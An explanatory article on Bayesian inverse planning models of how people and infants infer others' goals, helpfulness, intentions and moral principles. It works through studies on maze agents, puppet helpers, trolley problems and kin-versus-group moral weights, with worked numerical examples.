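# Bayesian inverse planning models of how people infer others' moral principles

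## How an observer can work back from an action to its motive

Bayesian inverse planning models are mathematical models from cognitive science that describe how an observer watches another person, the agent, and infers what the agent wants, values or considers wrong. In these models, observers have a rough mental model of how people choose, and use it to reason backwards from a choice to its probable motive. Early tests dealt with simple goals, such as where somebody is heading. Later work applied the same method to helping and harming, fairness, shared norms and punishment.

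*Rational inferences about social valuation* (Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides, 2023) uses the example of a lift to the airport. A person may offer a friend a ride at six in the morning but not offer one to an acquaintance, so the passenger can infer that a driver who gives up sleep probably cares about them. If the driver was going to the airport anyway, the passenger learns much less, although the ride is just as useful. The same reasoning applies to harm. If a woman grabs your scarf, it ends up stained whether she uses it to wipe tomato juice off her face or to stop her child's wound from bleeding, but only the first use gives you reason to expect bad treatment from her in future.

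### The choice model and its inversion

The observer has a model of how motives, beliefs and circumstances produce choices, called the forward model. In its simplest form, each of the agent's options leads to an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the agent wants it, all things considered. The agent tends to pick the option whose outcome has the highest utility. Motives affect choices through the utilities, so two people with the same options can act differently because they value the outcomes differently.

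Most of the models put "tends to" into numbers with the softmax choice rule:

P(option) = exp(β × U(option)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × U) over all options

Here U is utility and β is the agent's sensitivity to it. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows the agent takes the best option almost every time. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, trace the rule to Luce's and McFadden's work on choice from 1959 and 1974. The randomness stands for whatever the observer cannot see. It also has a practical use, because without it a single odd act would push the probability of a motive to zero and no later evidence could bring it back. The exact form of the noise seems to matter little. Quillien and colleagues leave out softmax and assume instead that the agent misperceives the payoffs slightly, and Jern and colleagues found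 that a different standard rule, the probit, matched people's judgments about as well. (Real people also depart from good choice in ways that are not random, through false beliefs or inconsistency over time, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point out.)

Planning runs from a motive to an action. Inverse planning runs from an action to a motive, and the step back uses Bayes' rule:

P(motive | action) ∝ P(action | motive) × P(motive)

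P(motive) is the prior, the probability the observer gave to the motive before seeing the action. P(action | motive) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that motive would take the action, which the observer gets by running the forward model. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate motive, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. The result is the posterior, the probability the observer gives to each motive after seeing the action. The sign ∝ means "proportional to" and shows that the formula leaves out the division.

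Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the act averaged over all the motives the observer considers, so an act that nearly anybody would perform barely changes the observer's beliefs. Jern and colleagues describe someone who takes a bag of four different candies over a bag with one. A liking for candy in general would explain this choice just as well as a love of any particular candy in the large bag.

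### Goals in a maze

The study that set the pattern for this work is Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. It opens with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. Perhaps she moves erratically, perhaps she changed her mind, or perhaps she had an errand, such as posting a letter, and is now off to her next destination. Baker and colleagues turned each of these explanations into a model with its own prior over goals:

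- A fixed-goal model, in which the agent pursues one destination throughout and any detour counts as noise.
- A changing-goal model, in which the agent may switch destination at any step with some probability.
- A subgoal model, in which the agent may want to pass through an intermediate point first.

Against these they set a simple heuristic that ignores planning: the agent's goal is probably whatever it last moved towards.

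Participants watched a small circle, described as an intelligent alien, move across a grid with three marked goals, A, B and C. The grid also had a wall, which in some displays had a gap the agent could use. In the forward model, each step carried a penalty proportional to its length until the agent reached its goal, so a rational agent would take the shortest available path. In the first experiment, the animation paused partway, and 16 participants picked the most likely goal and rated the others against it. In the second, 16 other people saw a longer path and judged which goal the agent had had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete journeys and predicted which route the same agent would take from a new starting place. The analysis correlated each model's predictions with the average human judgment, using a procedure that guards against overfitting.

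| | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Last-move heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal while the agent moves | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Route from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The figure of 0.97 does little to favor inverse planning, because a heuristic that does no planning reached 0.96. All the models agree on most displays, so the evidence for inverse planning comes mainly from the few where they differ. In one, the agent walked around the wall although the gap was open, and its next few steps fitted A and B equally well. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. The heuristic, which uses only the latest move, rated the two about equal. Participants were evidently considering the whole path, including the shortcut the agent did not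 take.

The third experiment separates the models far more clearly, but the subgoal model fit people's judgments best there, whereas the changing-goal model had fit best in the first two experiments. To explain the difference, Baker and colleagues suggest that participants assumed whichever kind of goal suited the animations they were watching. In support, they calculated how probable each model made the full set of animations in each experiment, and the model that made them most probable was always the one closest to people's judgments. This explanation is reasonable, though they arrived at it after seeing which model fit best in each experiment.

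In the maze, planning means finding a sequence of steps. When an agent makes a single choice between two options, planning only requires comparing the utilities of the two outcomes. Jern and colleagues call the backward inference in this case inverse decision-making. They had students rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy, or could tolerate a particular electric shock. The model's ranking correlated with the average human ranking at 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks, with no parameters fitted to their rankings.

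The rival to inverse decision-making was a weighted checklist of ten surface features, such as how many options the chooser had passed up. When the researchers fitted the checklist to some of the choices and tested it on others, it averaged 0.77 for candies and 0.69 for shocks. A version with a penalty for complexity did better, at 0.85 and 0.88. Inverse decision-making therefore has a clear lead for candies but almost none for shocks, where a single feature described 21 of the 39 people better than the model did.

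### One act, two possible motives

To get from candy to concern for others, the utility needs one more term:

U = own payoff + w × other's payoff

The number w is a moral weight: it sets how much the other person's welfare counts in the agent's choice. At w = 0 the agent ignores the other person, at w = 1 the agent counts the other's gains and losses like their own, and a negative w is spite. (Fuller models give the agent several such weights and let one person's utility contain other people's.)

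Suppose an agent can either do nothing, which leaves both people at 0, or help, which costs the agent 2 and gives the other person 4. The observer considers only w = 0 and w = 1, gives each a prior of 0.50, and assumes β = 1. For an agent with w = 0, helping has a utility of −2 and doing nothing has a utility of 0, so the softmax rule gives helping a probability of exp(−2) ÷ (exp(−2) + 1), or 0.12. For an agent with w = 1, helping has a utility of −2 + 4 = 2, and its probability is 0.88. The agent helps. Bayes' rule gives

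P(w = 1 | helped) = (0.88 × 0.50) ÷ (0.88 × 0.50 + 0.12 × 0.50) = 0.88

and the observer's belief that the agent cares has gone from 0.50 to 0.88.

Suppose helping also brings the agent a gain of 2. An agent who cares will almost always help, but one who does not care will usually help too, so seeing the agent help raises the observer's belief that the agent cares to only 0.53. The table also includes a more demanding act and the observer's beliefs after a refusal.

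| Payoffs from helping (agent, other) | P(help) if w = 0 | P(help) if w = 1 | Belief in w = 1 after help | Belief in w = 1 after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+2, +4) | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| (−2, +4) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (−4, +4) | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.34 |

An observer learns more from help that required a larger sacrifice. In the last row, where the sacrifice is greatest, even an agent with w = 1 helps only half the time, but an agent with w = 0 hardly ever does. The observer's belief shifts according to the ratio of these two probabilities. Refusing to help is strong evidence of indifference when helping would take little sacrifice, but weak evidence when it would take a lot. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) describes the same pattern for choices in general, using the example that a person who climbs to a high shelf for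 fruit must want it, whereas anybody might take fruit from a low one.

These results depend on the observer's assumptions. With a prior of 0.10 on w = 1, the same act of help at a cost of 2 raises the observer's belief in that motive only to 0.45. If the observer thinks the agent chooses almost at random, with β = 0.1, the belief rises from 0.50 to just 0.55. The list of candidate motives also matters, because Bayes' rule divides probability only among the motives on it. The 0.02 in the top row comes from a refusal that neither motive explains well, since even a selfish agent would want the gain of 2. If spite, w = −1, is added as a third candidate with an equal prior, its probability after the refusal is 0.88.

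People seem to respond to cost in this way. Quillien and colleagues showed participants two decisions by each of several imaginary partners and asked them to predict the partner's other decisions. One partner had given up $29 so that the participant could have $29. Another had given up only $5 in one decision and $9 in the other. Over the two decisions, each partner had given the participant $125 at a net cost of $14, so a participant who kept a running tally would have treated them alike. The model's best estimate of w was 1.53 for the partner who gave up $29 and 1.04 for the other. Across all partners, its predictions correlated with the participants' average predictions at 0.978 in an online sample and 0.988 among students. The money was hypothetical, so the results don't show how people judge when they have something to lose.

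Infants also make this inference before they can talk. Liu, Ullman and colleagues, in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested 80 infants across three experiments. In the first, 24 infants watched an animated character jump a low barrier to reach one figure but refuse to jump a medium one. The character did jump the medium barrier to reach a second figure. When it could then reach either figure with equal effort, the infants looked longer, a usual sign of surprise, if it went to the figure it had made less effort to reach before. Versions with steeper ramps and wider gaps gave the same result, so the height of a jump alone cannot explain it.

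But the observer often has to guess the cost. In *When giving more makes you look worse*, Horner, Btesh and colleagues had 129 people judge how much a giver cared about them when the giver had either $20 or $100 to share. When participants could not see which amount the giver had, they rated a gift of $25 as less caring than a gift of $20. A gift of $20 might be everything a poor giver has, whereas $25 can come only from a rich giver who is keeping three quarters of the money. The researchers' model, which infers the giver's means and the weight w together, predicts the same dip, and its predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.96. Participants used the prior less accurately. They were shown that the chance of a rich giver was 20 or 80 per cent, but their ratings fitted chances closer to 41 and 61 per cent.

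### A model of the observer's theory

Baker and colleagues present their model as an ideal observer, a calculation of the best inference available from given assumptions and evidence. A close match with human judgments therefore supports a claim about what people compute, but not about how they compute it. It doesn't imply that people multiply probabilities in their heads, or that the brain contains anything like the softmax formula. An observer might reason from a theory of how rational agents behave, or might imagine being in the agent's place and check what they themselves would do. The same equations describe both processes, and the maze experiments cannot distinguish between them.

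The forward model also describes the observer's beliefs about agents, rather than the agents themselves. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues state that people's intuitive theory of action may differ from how people really act. They compare the theory to intuitive physics, which is too simple but still good enough for catching a ball. An observer can therefore reason correctly from a false theory to a false conclusion about someone's character. A person who wanted to help may have planned badly, or may have faced a cost that nobody else noticed. Suppose, in the example above, that the agent refuses to help, and the observer believes that helping would have brought the agent a gain of 2 when it would have cost 4. The observer's confidence that the agent cares drops to 0.02, whereas it would have been 0.34 if the observer had known the true cost.

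## Inferring intentions: helping, hindering and harm as a means

In the earlier example of helping, the observer knew that the act was worth 4 to the other person, but usually the observer has to infer this too. For example, pushing a toy boat away from the bank helps a child who wants it to sail but hinders one who wants it back. To judge whether the push was kind, an observer has to infer what the child wants and whether the person pushing knew it. Harm adds another difficulty because one act often has several effects, and people judge the act differently depending on which effects the agent intended.

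### Helping as a goal about someone else's goal

In 2009, Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, extended the maze model to two agents, which they named Small and Large. Small only wants to reach an object, either a flower or a tree. Large may want one of these objects too, or may want to help or hinder Small. If Large has a social goal, each step brings it this reward:

Large's reward = ρ × E(Small's reward) − cost of Large's move

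E(Small's reward) is the reward that Large expects Small to get, and ρ is a moral weight like the earlier w, positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. To forecast Small's reward, Large needs a model of how Small plans, so the observer's forward model of Large contains Large's forward model of Small. Ullman and colleagues limit the nesting by assuming that Small does not reason about Large's motives and expects Large to move more or less at random.

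Each agent plans by solving a Markov decision problem, which lists the possible positions, the moves available, where each move leads and what reward it brings. The solution gives every move a long-run value, and the agent chooses among moves by the softmax rule. To get back from the moves to Large's goal, the observer considers every pair of goals the two agents might have:

P(Large's goal | moves) ∝ the sum, over Small's possible goals, of P(moves | both goals) × P(both goals)

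Because the sum covers all of Small's possible goals, the observer can recognize help without knowing in advance what Small wants. Suppose Small keeps edging towards the flower and Large keeps pushing it that way. The pair "Small wants the flower, Large wants to help" makes all these moves probable, so the observer learns both goals together. The model also averages over different values of ρ and over how far an object's appeal reaches. (A drinking fountain rewards only the person standing at it, whereas a flower is also pleasant from some way off.)

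Under this definition, Large helps Small whenever its move raises Small's expected reward, whether it pushes Small along, clears Small's path or steps aside.

### Adults watching two agents in a maze

To test the model, Ullman and colleagues made 24 short animations of Small and Large in a maze with a flower and a tree. Half the mazes also had a boulder that only Large could move. Large's moves always succeeded, but Small's failed about 40 per cent of the time. In one animation, Large passes over both objects, as if it might want either, and then steps into Small's way. In another, it moves the boulder off Small's shortest path, pushes Small onto the flower and lets it rest there. Twenty adults watched each animation in full and in three versions that stopped early, for a total of 96 clips. After each clip, they chose Large's goal from four options (flower, tree, help, hinder) and rated their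 confidence.

The rival model inferred goals directly from ten visual cues, such as how far Large had just moved, how close it was to Small, and how far each agent was from the two objects. The researchers fitted the cue weights to the participants' judgments. The table gives each model's correlation with those judgments.

| | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
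| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All goals together | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Full-length animations only | 0.97 | 0.77 |

Inverse planning did only slightly better than the cues overall, and the cues did better for the flower and the tree. Both models reached 0.84 at telling whether Large had a social goal at all, probably because an agent that moves away from both objects is unlikely to want either. Inverse planning was much better at telling helping from hindering, reaching 0.73 compared with 0.44 for the cues. In many clips where people were sure that Large was helping, or sure that it was hindering, the cue model gave helping and hindering about equal probability.

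The cues also transferred badly. When the researchers fitted the weights to the mazes without a boulder and tested them on the mazes with one, the correlation was 0.42, and in the other direction it was 0.36. Some of the 0.77 therefore came from overfitting. However, the result applies only to the ten cues tested. They included the change in Large's distance from each object but not the change in Small's, and a cue for whether Small had just moved closer to an object might have narrowed the gap.

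Participants' judgments sometimes differed from the inverse planning model's early in an animation. In one, Small was already at the entrance to the room with the flower when Large came up from behind, pushed it one step closer and went off to the tree. The push was strong evidence of helping for participants, but not in the model. Moving cost Large 1 and staying put cost 0.1, so on a single step a push is worth making only if ρ times the rise in Small's expected reward is more than 0.9. Small was so close to the flower that it hardly needed the push. People seem to have seen the push as kind even though it achieved little. Ullman and colleagues make the related point that people often help with a goal they think is probably out of reach, which an agent that cares only about Small's expected reward has no reason to do.

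### What infants make of a helper who could not have known

An observer could tell helping from hindering without considering the helper's mind, by working out what the needy agent wants and approving of whoever brings it about. In *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013) tested whether 10-month-old infants do only this or also consider what the helper knows.

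The infants watched a lion puppet behind a wall with two openings. A toy duck sat in front of one opening and a toy flower in front of the other. The lion reached through four times and always grasped the same toy, although the toys changed places between reaches. Doors then blocked both openings, and the lion jumped behind the wall but could not get through. Two elephant puppets took turns helping it through. One always raised the door to the toy the lion had grasped before, and the other always raised the door to the other toy. Each time, the lion went through and took the toy. Then an experimenter who did not know which elephant had done what held up both elephants and recorded which one the infant touched first.

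Ninety infants each saw one of three versions, with 30 infants per version. In the first version, the elephants were onstage while the lion chose between the two toys. In the second, they were offstage and could not have learned which toy the lion liked. In the third, they were onstage but the lion had only one toy to grasp, so its grasping revealed no preference. The elephants did the same things with the doors in all three versions.

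| Version | Infants who chose the elephant that gave access to the earlier toy | Full model | Rival that ignores the elephants' knowledge | Rival that treats any grasped toy as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion has a preference, elephants saw it | 24 of 30 | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Lion has a preference, elephants did not see it | 14 of 30 | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| Lion shows no preference | 14 of 30 | 50% | 50% | 80% |

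The percentages are the share of infants that each model predicts will choose that elephant. In the full model, a helpful elephant aims at whatever the lion wants, a hindering elephant aims at the opposite, and a neutral one picks at random. The elephant infers the lion's preference as the infant does, but only from what it has seen. If it has seen nothing, it does not know which toy the lion prefers, so a helpful elephant is as likely as a hindering one to open a given door. The infant then learns nothing about the elephant's character from its choice of door.

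The infants' choices followed this pattern, but the evidence is stronger for some parts of it than for others. The full model and the rival that ignores knowledge make the same predictions for the first and third versions, so only the choices of the 30 infants in the second version can distinguish them. Given the percentages in the table, the choices were 187 times as probable under the full model as under this rival. Hamlin and colleagues then ran a looser comparison in which a predicted preference could have any strength between 50 and 100 per cent, and the ratio fell to 5.8. This modestly supports the claim that infants consider what a helper knows. There is stronger evidence that they do more than favor access to any toy the lion has grasped, with a ratio of 33.9 even in the looser comparison.

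A simple cue in the puppet show, such as the way an elephant lifts a door, cannot explain why the infants had a preference in one version and none in the others. The puppeteer also did not seem to signal which elephant to choose. A coder who watched the shows without knowing the condition guessed which elephant the puppeteer wanted the infant to choose, and the guesses were unrelated to the infants' choices. However, the infants in the second version had seen less of the elephants by the time the doors came down. This gave them no reason to prefer either elephant, since both were equally unfamiliar, but it may have made the show harder to follow.

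### The dispute over infants' preference for helpers

The experiment with the lion built on a 2007 study by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom. Infants of 6 and 10 months saw a climber puppet fail to get up a hill, one character push it up and another push it down. They reached for the character that had pushed it up. *An Eye on Animacy and Intention* recounts that Scarf and colleagues responded in 2012 with evidence that these choices did not reflect social evaluation. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) describes one simpler explanation. The climber jumped excitedly after the helper pushed it up, so infants may have liked the helper because they associated it with a display of happiness. The lion took a toy after either elephant acted, so this objection applies less to the later experiment.

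Other researchers have had trouble finding the preference at all. In the largest attempt, dozens of laboratories tested hundreds of infants with the hill display. Lucca and colleagues, in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, interpret the result as evidence against a preference for helpers in this display. They conclude that the effect is weaker than earlier studies estimated, does not exist, or appears later in development.

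Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) take a more favorable view in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*. Hamlin led the original work. They acknowledge this result and four other papers with failed replications, but cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) that found the overall preference for prosocial characters robust. They also ran a new test over video calls, in which a puppet dropped its ball and one character returned it while another took it away. Eleven-month-olds looked more at the character that returned the ball.

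The coordinated study deserves more weight for the hill display, because a pool of small studies can overstate an effect if null results stay unpublished. That study does not directly contradict the result with the lion, which came from a different display. But the lion result also depends on a preference for helpers, and the figure of 24 out of 30 infants may well overstate how strong that preference is. The adult judgments in the maze do not depend on this dispute.

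Woo and colleagues then tested characters that were mostly consistent, and the infants did less well than an ideal observer would. Suppose a helpful character helps 80 per cent of the time and an unhelpful one 20 per cent. Four helpful acts and one unhelpful act, in any order, multiply the odds that the character is helpful by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 64. When the inconsistent act came last, the infants preferred the more helpful character in one planned analysis but not in the others. When it came first, they showed no preference. Infants may therefore respond to clear cases of help without weighing a mixed record as Bayes' rule requires.

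What infants learn about a helper is also uncertain. In the formula, ρ describes how Large feels about Small, which could reflect Large's kind character or a tie between the two. Woo and colleagues cite studies in which infants expected a helper to help new characters too, which suggests that the infants inferred a trait. By contrast, the 2026 paper *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* argues that infants treat help as a sign that one character cares about another.

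By 16 months, children seem to prefer characters who help when help is needed more (*Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks*, 2024). This fits the formula, in which help counts for more when it makes a larger difference to the recipient. Toddlers might also prefer these characters because taking on a harder task makes them look stronger or more competent, so the researchers ran a second experiment to rule this out. They concluded that the toddlers were judging the characters as helpers.

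### Means and side effects

An agent can cause harm without meaning to. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises a hand and hits a person who has just stood up. We blame the person who raised the hand more if the aim was to hit the other person than if it was to show eagerness to answer a question. Foreseen harm is harder to judge than accidental harm because the agent knows the harm will happen and acts anyway. The harm may be a means to the agent's goal or only a side effect.

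Philosophers and psychologists use trolley problems to study the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can throw a switch to divert it. In the side track case, the trolley goes onto another track and kills one man. In the loop track case, the other track leads back to the five, and the trolley would still reach them if hitting the man did not stop it. Five people live and one dies in both cases, yet people find it less permissible to throw the switch in the loop case.

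Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, offer a procedure for telling the means from the side effects. It starts from an influence diagram, a chart of the agent's decision with one node for each choice, each event that may follow, and each source of utility. Arrows show which nodes depend on which. The procedure then has three steps:

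1. Find the choice with the highest expected utility.
2. Fill in the outcome the agent can foresee from that choice, so that every node has a value, such as "the trolley hits the man: yes".
3. Delete nodes and solve the diagram again. If the best choice changes, the agent intended the outcome in those nodes. If it stays the same, the outcome was a side effect.

Suppose saving the five is worth 5 to the agent, the man's death is worth −1, and throwing a switch takes a little effort. In the side track case, throwing the switch is worth 4 minus the effort. If the modeller deletes the nodes for the man, throwing the switch is worth 5 minus the effort and the agent still does it, so hitting and killing him are side effects. If the modeller deletes the nodes for the five, throwing the switch brings only a death and some effort, so the agent doesn't throw it, which means that saving the five was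 intended.

In the loop case, deleting the man's death again leaves the choice unchanged. But if the collision is deleted, nothing stops the trolley from reaching the five, so the agent has no reason to throw the switch.

| Deleted from the diagram | Side track | Loop track |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the five | Choice changes: intended | Choice changes: intended |
| The trolley hitting the man | Same choice: side effect | Choice changes: intended |
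| The man's death | Same choice: side effect | Same choice: side effect |

In everyday terms, the agent in the loop case uses the man's death to save the others. The procedure counts only the trolley hitting him as intended, not his death, since the plan would work just as well if he survived. This result depends on how the modeller divides up the events. If the diagram had a single node for "the trolley hits and kills the man", his death would be intended too. The procedure does not determine which diagram is right, and a person who wanted to excuse the agent could always draw one that divides the events further. This matters less here for judging permissibility, because being hit by a trolley is already a harm.

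The full definition refers to sets of nodes because an agent can have more than one sufficient reason. Suppose that throwing a switch would save a friend and a stranger and harm nobody. Deleting either one's node leaves the choice unchanged, because saving the other is reason enough, but deleting both nodes changes it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of nodes whose deletion changes the choice.

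Intentions can also cover acts the agent has yet to perform. In another of their cases, the trolley is heading for one person. The first switch sends it towards five people, and a second switch further on sends it down an empty track. The best plan is to throw both, so an observer who reasons about the whole plan and sees the agent throw the first switch concludes that the agent means to save everybody, even though that act alone would kill five. The researchers therefore expect people to find the first act permissible.

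### From intention to permissibility

So far the agent's wishes have been known, but a real observer sees only that the agent threw the switch and has to infer the wishes as well. The agent may value every life equally, may follow a norm (a shared rule) that loved ones count for more, or may want somebody dead. The observer's model draws a set of wishes and a norm at random from the prior, solves the resulting diagram and keeps the draw if the best choice matches what the agent did. The kept draws are samples from the posterior.

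Suppose the agent diverts the trolley from one stranger onto two. A well-meaning agent would hardly ever do this, so most of the sampled agents that remain wanted to kill. If the one person on the main track is the agent's brother, the norm about loved ones explains the same choice, and the observer has much less reason to suspect malice. Participants judged the two cases this way, and found it much more permissible to divert the trolley when it saved the brother.

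The probability that an observer finds the act permissible then combines the inferred intention with the consequences:

P(permissible) = 0.8 × f(1 − P(intended harm)) + 0.2 × g(lives saved − lives lost)

Here f and g are S-shaped curves that turn their inputs into numbers between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−7 × (x − 0.7)))

g(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.3 × x))

If an act saves five people and kills one, the net number of lives saved is 4. The formula then gives 0.84 when the observer puts the probability of intended harm at 0.05, and 0.31 when the observer puts it at 0.50.

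Consequences have little direct effect on the verdict. Going from a net gain of four lives to a net loss of four lowers it by only 0.11, whereas going from certainty that the agent meant no harm to certainty that the agent meant harm lowers it by 0.71. But the number of lives also affects what the observer infers about the agent's intentions. Killing five to save one makes the observer suspect that the agent wanted the five dead, and the verdict drops mainly because of that suspicion.

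To test the model, the researchers recruited 100 people online and described 11 versions of the side track case, with one, two or five strangers or the agent's brother on each track. In every version the agent threw the switch. Participants said whether this was permissible, whether the agent did it to kill those on the side track, and whether the agent did it to save those on the main track. They also judged whether the agent believed in valuing all lives equally or only loved ones.

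The model's predictions correlated with participants' average answers at 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and at 0.95 with three. Participants were always more likely to infer an intention to save than an intention to kill, even though every act both saved and killed. They were most likely to infer an intention to kill when the agent saved no more lives than were lost, or sent the trolley towards the agent's own brother. They judged killing the brother less permissible than killing a stranger to save the same number of people, and judged saving him less permissible the more strangers died as a result.

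However, all 11 versions used the side track, where the harm is never a means. The correlation of 0.97 therefore supports the account of how people infer and weigh wishes and norms, but it does not test the procedure for identifying means. To support that procedure, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on earlier findings that people judge the loop case more harshly. Their model matches the direction of this difference but does not predict its size. A rule that forbids using a person as a means, whatever the results, would also predict the direction.

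### Effort and harm in animated collisions

Trolley stories describe what the agent can do and what will follow. When people watch an event, they have to infer this from movement, and they often make a moral judgment very quickly. Iliev and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the judgment comes directly from visible features, such as how far the agent traveled, how fast, at what angle, and whether there was contact. On this account, a longer approach to the victim looks worse. The account is the moral counterpart of the cue model that Ullman and colleagues tested in the maze.

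Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021), in *Moral dynamics*, argue that people first infer what the agent wanted. In their model, the observer has an intuitive theory of physics, roughly Newton's mechanics with some noise, and uses it to estimate how much force the agent applied. Force takes effort, so the earlier reasoning about costly help carries over to harm: an agent who goes to great trouble to cause it must have wanted it badly. Sosa and colleagues put this in a simple formula:

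blame ∝ the agent's desire for the harm ≈ total effort spent on causing it

Only effort that serves the harm adds to the blame. If the agent runs in circles before pushing the victim, the extra distance does not add to it. The formula agrees with earlier experiments that Sosa and colleagues cite, in which people read about thefts with the same outcome and judged the thief more harshly when the theft took more effort.

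The animations show a blue agent, a green patient and a red fireball. The fireball burns the patient, who cannot see it, but the agent can see it and is immune. This makes it clear without words that an agent who pushes the patient into the fireball knows what will happen, so the observer only has to judge how much the agent wanted it.

Sosa and colleagues ran two experiments. The first repeated the study by Iliev and colleagues, and the effort model accounted for the results that had seemed to support a direct link from visible features to judgment. This result alone cannot decide between the accounts, because an agent that travels further usually also makes more effort. The second experiment is the stronger test because it used a wider range of situations and asked for graded judgments. Sosa and colleagues report that the model captured both the pattern and the degree of people's judgments.

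The formula is still a shortcut for full Bayesian inference. Effort gives only a lower bound on how much an agent wanted the harm, since an agent who wanted it badly may have needed only a light push to cause it. A fully Bayesian observer would treat the light push as weak evidence and rely mostly on the prior, but the formula assigns little blame. It assigns none to an agent who stands still and watches the fireball reach the patient, even if stepping in would have taken hardly any effort.

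## Inferring how much others value kin, group and strangers

In the models described so far, each moral weight describes how one agent feels about one other person. An observer who sees Large push Small onto the flower learns that Large cares about Small, but can only guess how Large would treat anyone else. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposes that people value others for general reasons, such as kinship or shared nationality. An observer who infers these reasons can predict how the agent will treat people neither of them has met.

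The proposal also addresses how children learn morality. Adults rarely state their principles, so a child mostly sees particular decisions, such as an uncle hiring his nephew. Yet children learn to judge cases they have never seen, and their judgments differ between societies. Some societies regard hiring a relative as corruption, others as a duty. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to learning a language, where children also infer general rules from scattered examples.

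### Weights on principles and weights on persons

The agent's utility extends the earlier helping example to many people:

U = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × the sum, over all other people, of (α × that person's welfare)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about others in general, and each α is the moral weight on one particular person. The agent's utility is recursive because it includes other people's utilities. In the simulations, those inner utilities are purely selfish. In a fuller version, they can also include concern for others, so a woman who loves her brother also gives some weight to his wife because he cares about her.

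Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues derive each α from six principles:

- Self: the agent's own welfare.
- Kin: relatives.
- In-group: people who share a group that the culture treats as morally relevant, such as a nation or religion.
- All people: everybody except the agent.
- Direct reciprocity: particular people with whom the agent has a cooperative tie, such as friends.
- Indirect reciprocity: fellow members of a wider community of cooperators, such as friends of friends.

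The agent gives each principle a weight w. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and γ is 1 minus the weight on self. The weight on a person is then

α = φ + the sum, over the principles, of (w × f)

Here f is 1 if the principle covers the relationship between the agent and that person, and 0 if it doesn't. The term φ stands for any feeling the principles leave out, such as love or hatred for one individual.

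Suppose Ana lives in a village with her brother, and an observer considers two moral theories she might hold. Both give a weight of 0.50 to self and 0.05 to all people. The first gives 0.40 to kin and 0.05 to the in-group, and the second swaps these two weights. Ana has no reciprocal ties or special attachments. She can give up 2 so that somebody else gains 10, and she chooses by the softmax rule with β = 5, the value used in the simulations.

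| Person Ana could help | α if she favors kin | P(help) | α if she favors the village | P(help) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| Another villager | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.998 |
| An outsider | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Ana's brother is a relative, a villager and a person, so three principles add up to his 0.50 under either theory. If the observer starts with equal belief in the two theories and sees Ana help her brother, that belief does not change. If the observer instead sees her help another villager, the belief that she favors the village rises from 0.50 to 0.93. The predicted probability that she will help a villager who has just moved in, averaged over both theories, also rises, from 0.54 to 0.93.

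### Why principles take less data

Twenty people have 380 weights on one another, since each of them values 19 others. Six principles reduce this to 120 numbers, one per principle for each person. The reduction grows with the population. A newcomer adds 20 weights for how the others value her, but an observer who knows their principles and her relationships can calculate all 20 without seeing how anyone treats her.

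The observer saves more data by assuming that people in the same group have similar principles. In this hierarchical model, each individual's weights scatter around an average for the group:

individual's weights ~ Normal(group average, spread within the group)

The observer starts out knowing neither the individual weights nor the group average, and infers both together. Each decision a villager makes is therefore evidence about the average, and through it about every other villager's weights.

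A simplified calculation with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose an observer has watched many villagers and estimates that their average weight on kin is 0.40. The observer's best guess for Ben, a villager they have never seen act, is also 0.40. Ben then does something that, taken alone, suggests a weight of 0.10, with a standard error of 0.10. If villagers' weights vary little (a standard deviation of 0.05), the observer's estimate for Ben falls only to 0.34. If they vary a lot (a standard deviation of 0.20), it falls to 0.16. This pooling speeds up learning about typical members but makes the observer slow to recognize a dissenter in a group that seems uniform. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fix the spread in advance, although they note that an observer could learn that some groups vary more than others.

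The observer also has to infer some of the relationships. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that people can see who is related to whom and who belongs to which group, but not who has a cooperative tie with whom. If Ana helps someone outside the village, she may care about people in general or just be friends with that person. The model's prior makes personal ties rare, so the observer infers one only when the decisions are hard to explain without it. For indirect reciprocity, each person has a 50 per cent prior chance of belonging to the cooperative community.

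### What a simulated learner infers

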